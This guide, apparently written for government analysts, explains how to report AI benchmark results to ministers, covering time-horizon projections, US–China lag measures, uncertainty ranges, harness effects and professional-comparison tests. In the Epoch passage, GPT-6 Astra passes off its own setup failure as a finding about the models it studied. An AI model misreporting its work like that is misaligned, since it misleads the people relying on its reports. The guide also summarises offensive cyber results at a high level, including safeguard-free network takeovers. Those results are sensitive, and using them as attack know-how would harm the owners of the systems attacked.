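Some projections assume that AI will speed up its own development. After METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, Cotra summed up her analysis as "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year." The sentence properly includes the condition, but few officials could judge how likely it is, and they will remember the conclusion.

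To see how much a changing doubling time matters, suppose that the horizon starts at 27 hours and the doubling time at 3.6 months, and that each doubling takes either 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Assumption | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 220 hours | 1,100 hours |
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
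| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

After one year the three projections are less than a factor of two apart, and METR's measurements are too noisy to tell them apart reliably. After two years the fastest assumption gives a horizon of nearly 20 years of full-time human work, while the slowest gives about half a year. The fastest also can't hold forever, because its doubling times add up to only 36 months, after which the horizon would be infinite. Readers need to know which curve the writer assumed to make sense of a projection beyond about a year, so in most briefings it is better to stop at a year.

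### Wording for a conditional projection

A projection for a minister should give the present figure, the condition, the resulting value in familiar units and at least one other condition with its result. For METR's horizon, the long-run doubling time of 196 days makes a natural second case:

> In November 2026, the best public AI models had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. If this length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027. If it returns to its slower long-run pace, it will be about 100 hours. Progress could be faster or slower than both. The figures cover software tasks with answers that a computer can check, so they are not a sound basis for predicting other kinds of work.

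"On current trends" is a weaker way to begin, because it doesn't specify a trend or include an alternative. "AI is on course to do seven weeks' work by next November" leaves out the condition, the success rate and the field.

The writer should also not promise an early check on which path is right. By March 2027 the faster path gives 54 hours and the slower one 40, but METR's plausible range for a single model has been as wide as 5 to 66 hours, so one new result in the spring will not distinguish them. A year's results might, because the two paths will then differ by nearly a factor of three.

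For a percentage score, the sentence has to allow for the ceiling:

> If scores keep rising as they have since [date], models will solve about [number] of every 100 problems by [date]. Above a score of about 90, the test can measure little further progress, and a new one will be needed. A high score would not by itself mean that AI can do [the work the reader cares about].

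## Report a lead or lag between developers or countries

On 9 October 2026, China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models was around 3%, the smallest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, on the technology site Tom's Hardware, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Both could be right, because a gap can shrink on one measure while it grows on another.

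### Why the gap closes on some measures

Fogelson and colleagues compare two developers that both benefit from cheaper chips and better training methods. One also spends more each year on computing power to train its models, while the other's spending stays the same, so it improves only through those shared gains. The researchers prove that the gap between the two on any bounded score must eventually shrink to zero.

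If two people fill identical baths, one from a much faster tap, the difference in water level grows at first, shrinks once the faster bath is nearly full, and disappears when both are full. The difference in how many litres have come out of the taps keeps growing for as long as the water runs. The slower bath fills only if its tap keeps running, and likewise a developer that stopped improving would never catch up.

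On a measure with no upper limit, the gap usually lasts. It closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of training computation. At exactly that pace, the gap stays constant, and each equal step up requires doubling the number of digits in the computation. Most familiar measures rise faster. A composite index, for example, rises by roughly the same number of points each time computation triples. By the paper's estimates, the fast developer's computation triples relative to the slow one's every year, so the slow one falls that many points further behind each year.

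### One trend, three gaps

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, and that both developers were level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The slow developer then follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published constants give these values:

| Date | Fast developer's horizon | Slow developer's horizon | Gap in success on one-hour tasks | Slow developer's lag |
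|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 0 points | 0 months |
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 22 minutes | 22 points | 11 months |
| March 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 33 points | 22 months |
| March 2029 | 123 hours | 5 hours | 19 points | 32 months |
| March 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 7 points | 43 months |

Every column describes the same two developers. In 2031 the slow one completes 92% of one-hour tasks and the fast one nearly all of them, so the difference has almost disappeared for someone with one-hour tasks, but it is larger than ever for someone who wants to hand over months of work. The gap in completion rates closes later on longer tasks. On four-hour tasks it peaks at about 47 percentage points around the end of 2027 and then shrinks.

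Fogelson and colleagues call these figures stylised estimates, not forecasts, and real horizons have already grown faster. The slow developer also doesn't represent China's leading companies well. It would be about 20 months behind by now, much more than any recent measurement. One reason is that the Chinese companies have increased their computing power. According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's main model in April 2026 used about three times as much training computation as its main model in December 2024.

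### Thresholds and contests

Sometimes decision makers need to know whether a rival's cheap model can do a particular dangerous thing at all. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. A minister worried about this attack learns little from how much better the best American model is. The useful figures are bounded ones, such as how often the attack works, and the date a downloadable model first managed it.

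Other questions are about a contest, where the result depends on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the gap between cheap and expensive computers has closed when measured by win rates against people. But the smartphone still loses to a much stronger chess program. A contract that always goes to the best bidder works the same way, since even a tiny lead wins it. For a contest, the writer needs a relative measure, such as the win rate against that rival, or an unbounded measure.

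Some dangers depend both on whether a model passes a threshold and on how it compares with rival models. A model needs a certain level of skill to break into a company, but the number of companies it can attack at once has no obvious ceiling, and whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the defender's AI.

The distinction matters most for export controls, which limit a country's access to advanced chips. Suppose that controls held a country to the slow developer's pace in the table. The fast developer reaches 80% success on one-hour tasks in mid-2026 and the restricted country in early 2029, so on this measure the controls delay it by 2.7 years. By then, its horizon is 5 hours and its rival's is about 126. Officials need more detail than "export controls are working". One who wants time to prepare for a dangerous ability needs to know how long the delay is, and one who wants a lasting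 advantage needs to know whether the advantage lies in something without an upper limit.

The theorem concerns the long run, which may be too far off to help a government. It also assumes that better training methods spread to everyone, but Fogelson and colleagues accept that companies may keep some of them secret, which would slow the catch-up.

### Points, win rates and months

In mid-2026, according to FutureSearch (2026), Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had 51. On Arena, Fable 5 was rated 1,507 and the highest-rated open-weight model, GLM-5.1, 1,471. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the Artificial Analysis index, reported a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. Fable 5's lead over the best open-weight model could therefore be reported as 9 index points, an expected win rate of 55 in 100 on Arena,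 or 3.4 months.

Points are the hardest of the three to interpret. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 times in 100, but if DeepSeek V4 already succeeds 95 times in 100, GPT-5.5 can do at most 5 percentage points better. The gap also varied across CAISI's individual tests. GPT-5.5 led by 34 percentage points on a test of rewriting software in another programming language, but the two models tied at 96% on one of the mathematics tests.

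A percentage gap is even worse if the writer doesn't say what it is a percentage of. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. If the underlying score has a ceiling, we should eventually expect a record low even if the slower side is falling further behind. In the table above, the gap in success falls from 33 points to 7 while the lag in months doubles.

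A win rate is the best way to report a contest between models, as long as the summary names the judge and the kind of question. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's comparisons of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. The article showed America losing its lead only in that kind of work. In Arena's broader text ranking, it reported only that Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 had already replaced as Anthropic's flagship.

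### How analysts count the months

Officials hear "months behind" more than any other form, and it suits threshold questions because it is already a length of time. Epoch AI calculated how many months behind open-weight models were between 1 January and 28 May 2026 as follows.

1. For each day, take the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Look back through the record of the best scores, and find the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than this one.
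3. Count the days since then.
4. Average the result over all the days.

The average lag was four months, or 8 index points. "Not significantly better" is a generous test, because the open-weight model passes if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the simulations Epoch AI uses to allow for uncertainty. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the same data gave a lag of six months.

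The lag also depends on which day the analyst measures it. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 at its release on 20 April, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed on 18 November, so Kimi was at least five months behind on the stricter test. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag only on the day of each release, when it is shortest. If a model is 3.4 months behind at release and its successor comes three months later, the average lag over that period is 4.9 months.

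The choice of test affects the measured lag the most. The table shows how many months two Chinese models trailed the best American ones, according to different testers. The AISI figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the last GLM-5.2 figure comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
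|---|---|---|
| The developer's own comparison | 2 | At most 2, for coding |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, long simulated attack | More than 7 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, several fields combined | 8 | 6 |

The developers' own figures are the most flattering, probably because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. Developers can also tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

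Whether the gap is closing also depends on who measures it. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months. Epoch AI's most recent estimates, from September and October 2026, are about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven for hacking. Most current figures therefore fall between four and eight months, and I doubt a briefing could justify a narrower range.

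### What "months behind" hides

The number of months in a lead or lag depends on how fast the leader was improving. Epoch AI estimates that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An 8-point gap is about seven months at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one.

A constant lag can hide a widening gap in capability. When METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, the leader's horizon was 1.8 times as long as that of a developer six months behind. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the same lag makes it 3.2 times as long, or about 27 hours compared with 8.5.

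Most estimates also leave out unreleased models. If American companies use their best models internally for three months before anyone else can test them, a measured lag of four months is really seven. Epoch AI says its figure is probably too low for this reason and because open-weight models do worse on private tests.

A lag describes the past. AISI reasonably treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities, but warns that it does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps two American models made in April 2026. Extending the trend is riskier. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and, half-jokingly, forecast that open models would catch up on the date the line reached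 zero. That date has passed, and open-weight models are still months behind.

A summary for a minister should name the two models, the tests and the tester, and it should include a second field if the lag differs there:

In July 2026, a US government body tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese AI model that anyone can download. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months before it. On hacking tests, it matched an American model released four months before it. The comparison excludes models that American companies have not released, and it does not show how soon downloadable models will match today's best.

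If the minister's question is about a contest, "months" should give way to the result against the rival:

> On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 in 100.

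## State how uncertain the number is

A range such as "four to eight months behind" shows that a figure is uncertain but not why. Readers can doubt a figure about AI for several reasons, and a sentence like "these results are uncertain" doesn't distinguish between them.

| Source of doubt | What might be wrong | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The testers used a limited number of tasks, and other tasks would have given another result | A range |
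| Conditions | The instructions, tools or spending per task may differ from what the reader has in mind | Each result with its setup and cost |
| Relevance | The test may not stand for the real activity | A sentence naming the work that the test leaves out |

Adding a thousand tasks to a test reduces the doubt about sampling, but it doesn't show how the model would do with other tools or in a real office. (The next section covers relevance.)

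### What a confidence interval covers

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it gave a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The best estimate was about five hours, but the data were compatible with anything from about two to 20 hours.

The interval shows how much the result would change with a different draw of tasks. METR's tasks come in families of similar ones, about 80 in the current version. As METR explains in its March note, a computer picks families at random, allowing repeats, does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, and then fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

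Values near five hours are more plausible than those near the ends of the interval, and the interval does not mean that the model can handle any task of two to twenty hours. The interval is also lopsided. The estimate is 2.6 times the lower end, while the upper end is 4.2 times the estimate, so a single "plus or minus" figure can't describe it.

For a percentage score, a rough 95% margin is 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A score of 75% on GPQA's 448 questions has a margin of about 4 points either way. A score of 72.5% on the 43 hardest FrontierMath problems has a margin of about 14 points. The published margin for that score was about 7 points, which looks like one standard error, a range that contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Writers should check whether a published margin is a standard error or a 95% margin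 before copying it.

### Why the range widens when a test runs out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. If the model solves every task, METR can estimate its minimum horizon but not its maximum. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. METR can learn almost nothing from those results about whether the model's horizon is 10 hours or 40.

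The result therefore depends on the few long tasks. Joel Becker of METR told a journalist that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 hours to 8 or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR narrowed the range for Opus 4.5 by adding more long tasks to its test in January 2026. The upper end had been 11 times the lower end, and afterwards it was about four times the lower end. A month later, Opus 4.6 did well on many of the long tasks too, and its range was 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12. New long tasks are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, if it could find someone willing to do it.

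A percentage score can have a small margin of error even when the test can no longer tell models apart. Lee notes that since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. The margin formula gives smaller margins as scores approach 100%, so these scores look precise.

### Do wide ranges hide real differences?

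The April post calls METR's intervals "egregious". The range for GPT-4 overlaps substantially with the range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable. A minister who saw only the two ranges might conclude that nothing had improved. Similarly, the lower end of Opus 4.5's range is below GPT-5's estimate, even though *The Autonomous Frontier*, a self-published book, describes the rise from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes as the fastest sustained improvement METR had recorded.

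LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that the differences between models are "generally significant" because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. Suppose METR could have chosen any of three sets of tasks, and model A's horizon would have been 2, 4 or 8 hours depending on the set, while model B's would have been 3, 6 or 12. The ranges, 2 to 8 and 3 to 12, overlap a lot, but B's horizon is 1.5 times as long as A's on every set.

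This reply is right in principle, but a reader can't check it from the chart, because METR calculates each model's interval separately. A writer who wants to report that one model beats another should ask the testers what the interval is for the difference between the two.

The reply also fails when one model is unusually good at a handful of tasks. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from five machine-learning research tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on. If Opus 4.5's horizon changed as little as most models' did, excluding the public tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from about 2.5 times Opus 4.5's to about 1.5 times.

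### The same model at 70% and at 100%

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. It did so on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Mowshowitz's post on the model.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. A program called a harness shows the model each stage of the game and passes on its moves. After each move, ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model chose to write. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises the history when it gets long.

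ARC Prize published results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before it acts. Four of these levels are enough to show the pattern.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
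| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

One model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same test, and a confidence interval would not have shown that spread. Reporting GPT-6.2 Astra's result as "70% to 100%" would also be wrong, because readers would take the range for a margin of error and settle on about 85%, a score nobody measured.

The comparison that spread in September was 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, these results come from different setups. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

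In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because ChatGPT does. The argument is reasonable, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score. ARC Prize replies, also reasonably, that a fair comparison between companies needs one plain interface for everyone, and it now publishes both results with labels. The standard result is the better starting point for an official choosing between suppliers, while the adapted one is more useful for learning what a product can already do.

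Setup doesn't always matter this much. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, and found no significant difference from METR's usual software. Without such a check, writers can't know whether the setup matters, so they should at least name it.

ARC-AGI-3 scores need explaining because they compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, rather than giving the percentage of games solved. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that ARC Prize's average human tester would score 48%.

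#### Why a score needs its cost

More computing often raises a model's score, as it did when AISI lifted its token limit. If model A solves 60% of tasks at $5 per task and model B solves 70% at $500 per task, a briefing that gives only the scores will make B look better, although almost no office would choose it. A rise in scores from one year to the next could also come from a bigger budget.

The effort setting isn't a reliable guide to cost. In ARC Prize's results, maximum effort was the cheapest way to run GPT-6 Astra on both setups, probably because a model that plans well wastes fewer moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots every score against the cost per task. These costs are easier to judge when compared with what people are paid for the same work. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

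### How readers take ranges and words

Officials often worry that admitting doubt will make their audience trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as migration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

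People also disagree about what words for probabilities mean. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and publishes a table of such definitions. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked 10,792 people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's reports were meant to convey. The answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, for "very likely" and "very unlikely" alike. When the sentence gave the numbers next to the word, answers moved towards the official meanings and people distinguished the terms better. This held across 17 languages. An earlier American experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por had found that people's views on climate change affected how they read the words, and that adding numbers helped whatever their views. Ministers' existing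 hopes or fears about AI probably affect how they read "likely" in a similar way.

People can agree on a phrase about uncertainty and still mean very different probabilities by it. In 1951 an American intelligence assessment called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the assessment, later wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

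American agencies now have a standard list of probability terms, on which "very likely" means 80% to 95%, a different meaning from the climate panel's. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested ways of presenting that list on 924 people. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning when people saw only the words, and 66% did when the numbers followed each word in brackets. Putting the numbers in a table that opened with a click, or in a note that appeared when the mouse was over the word, brought no substantial improvement. Definitions in a footnote or an annex will probably do no better.

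Most of the participants in these studies were members of the public. The best evidence on officials comes from *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), which reports experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action and more open to gathering further information, although critics had feared that numbers would make decision makers overconfident. However, participants who had to estimate probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers.

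None of these experiments used AI test results, but together they support a simple rule. A measured result should have a numerical range and needs no adjective. A judgement that nobody can calculate, such as whether a trend will continue, should have both a word and a number, as in "likely (about 70%)". The same applies to "reliably", which AISI and the *International AI Safety Report* use for a success rate of 80%, and which could be written as "reliably (four times in five)".

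### Caveats that survive copying

Thomas Kwa of METR told MIT Technology Review that he expected the caveats to get lost in the hype whatever METR did. Some evidence supports him, including the Coast FM story that AI was "getting twice as good". Even METR's chart cut off the top of the range for Opus 4.6, according to the April post.

The first summary should include the range, because nobody further along the chain can restore it. METR revised its estimate for Opus 4.5 twice within about four months, by roughly half an hour each time. A minister given only the first figure might think that METR kept making mistakes, while one given "about 2 to 20 hours" would see that nothing important had changed. Van der Bles and colleagues' results suggest that including the range would have reduced trust only slightly.

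A range matters most when the reader would act differently at its two ends. For example, an estimate that a model can handle five-hour tasks might have a range of two to 20 hours. If a department would need new controls at 20 hours but not at two, the five-hour figure alone doesn't show that it might need them. If it would do the same in both cases, a brief mention of the range is enough.

Caveats in separate sentences are the easiest to lose. When ministers repeated AISI's doubling time in April, the figure survived and AISI's explanation of it didn't. It is therefore safer to build the caveat into the phrase that contains the number, and to put the range before the best estimate:

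> METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person about 5 hours, but the true length could be anywhere from 3 to 12 hours (January 2026, METR's own setup).

Putting the range first, as in "3 to 12 hours, with a best estimate of about 5", keeps it in the sentence if someone cuts everything after the comma. "About 5 hours (range 3 to 12)" contains the same information but loses the range if someone deletes the brackets. Rounding also helps, because "4 hours 49 minutes" suggests more precision than METR's estimate has.

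If the doubt is about conditions, the line should give both results and start with the standard one:

> GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, at a cost of $19,000.

A journalist who quotes only the first half of this will understate what the model can do, but readers can still compare the result with those of other companies' models. The writer can test any such line by cutting it at each comma and bracket and checking that what remains is still true. No wording will stop a headline writer who wants "AI scores 99.9%", but most people who shorten a line do so less deliberately.

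## Say what the number means outside the test

A summary can give the score, the range and the setup correctly and still leave a minister asking what the model can actually do. Writers usually answer by translating the score into something familiar. They can describe a milestone, compare the model with professionals, report how much time it saves people at work, or place it on a scale of levels. (Time horizons, covered earlier, are a translation too.)

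### Milestones

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, reports a result that is easy to picture. Zero Energy simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI protected it much as a careful company would and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not plant a weakness for the models to find. With no human help, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

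*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's explainer *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) covers most of the conditions that made the test easier or harder than a real attack.

| Condition | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Nobody was watching the network or responding | Easier |
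| A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | Easier |
| AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off | Easier than for a user of the public version |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Mixed: less to search, but fewer ways in |
| The models had no internet access and no human guiding them | Harder |

Several newspapers and websites dropped these conditions. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, kept the word "test" in the headline, but the five hours come from the model's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, each roughly a third of the median. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, also put the best run in the headline but gave the median in the article. Benchmark.pl's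 headline, *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), translates as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it", which a reader could take for an attack on Britain. As Thesis9 points out, the contrast between five hours and five months also compares breaking into a network with building one, and a comparison with human attackers would be more useful.

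A minister's version could be:

> In a government test, two OpenAI models took over a small but well-protected simulated company network without human help in all 23 completed runs. A typical run by the newer model cost $168. Nobody was defending the network, the models began with more access than planned, and their safeguards were off. The test does not show whether they could take over the network of a company whose security staff are watching.

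If the third sentence is cut, the reader will probably conclude that a good security team offers no protection. If "simulated" is cut too, the sentence describes a real crime.

How much the conditions matter also depends on the reader. A bank worried about customers misusing ChatGPT can be somewhat reassured by the safeguards, but an official planning for late 2027 can't, because downloadable models have been four to eight months behind the best ones and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

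A milestone is a good way to explain a score when the reader wants to know whether something is possible at all. The NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, used this milestone in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to tell organisations that AI progress "changes the risk calculus". A board can act on that without knowing how much better the new models are.

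Milestones make progress look more sudden than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, but AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a bigger budget or different instructions. A milestone's date also depends partly on when the testers finished building the test. Zero Energy took five months to build and was solved the first time AISI used it, so the ability existed before December, but nobody knows how long before.

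Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still get 12 in a row about one time in 20. More importantly, all 23 runs were on the same network, so they give firm evidence about that network and much less about others.

AISI's wording of an earlier milestone is a good example. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier simulated attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI concluded that the model was "at least" capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" to which it already had access. This wording specifies the kind of target, and "at least" shows that the test found a minimum.

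### Comparisons with professionals

"Matches professionals" sounds like the most useful thing a minister could hear. The best-known source for such claims is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 and which works like this:

1. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP.
2. Experienced people in those occupations (14 years on average) wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.
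3. A professional and a model each did the task.
4. Another professional from the same occupation compared the two results without knowing which was which, and judged one better or called them equally good.

The usual headline number is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, reached just under 48%, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

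Ties count in the model's favour on this measure, so 50% does not mean that the model is level with the professionals, though many readers will assume it does. If a model is exactly as good as the professionals and the judges call 30 of every 100 comparisons a tie, it will win 35 and lose 35, so it "wins or ties" 65%. A summary should give wins, ties and losses separately, as in "better 35 times in 100, equal 30, worse 35".

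The judgement also covers only a finished document. The tasks come with full instructions, whereas much of a professional's job is finding out what the client wants. A loss could mean a slightly duller report or a dangerous mistake.

OpenAI seems to have stopped leading with GDPval. In October, EconoTimes (2026) reported that the company had published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

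Epoch AI's tests suggest caution about that phrase. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the checklist they would use for an employee. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist on average. Every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newer models had not met the standard either.

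Meeting 65% of the checklist does not mean that 65% of the work is done, because the items a model meets tend to be the easier ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of the runs to return no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A manager would have to spot that mistake before any of the correct items were useful.

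The test may also understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score can stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the job. The sample is also small, and the judges were deciding whether AI could do their own jobs.

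Which work a test covers matters as much as how it is judged. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a rival test on which the best model scored 12%. They think choosing occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake, so they chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to be worth most, such as chip design and finance. That is reasonable for an investor, but they deliberately left out government, so a permanent secretary can learn very little from the 12% or from later gains.

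The most honest way to claim that an AI matches human experts is to state what the claim leaves out. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He adds that this excludes dealing with other people and the physical world, as well as most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

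### Measured effects on people's work

A finance minister may care only whether staff get more done with AI, not how AI compares with professionals. Researchers can measure this directly by letting a random half of the staff use AI, or by choosing at random which tasks staff may use it for.

The measured effects of AI on people's work vary widely. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 14%. The gain was about a third for new agents and almost nothing for the most experienced. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and improved the quality. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that consultants using GPT-4 worked about 25% faster on suitable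 tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to get the right answer on a task the researchers had chosen because the model was bad at it.

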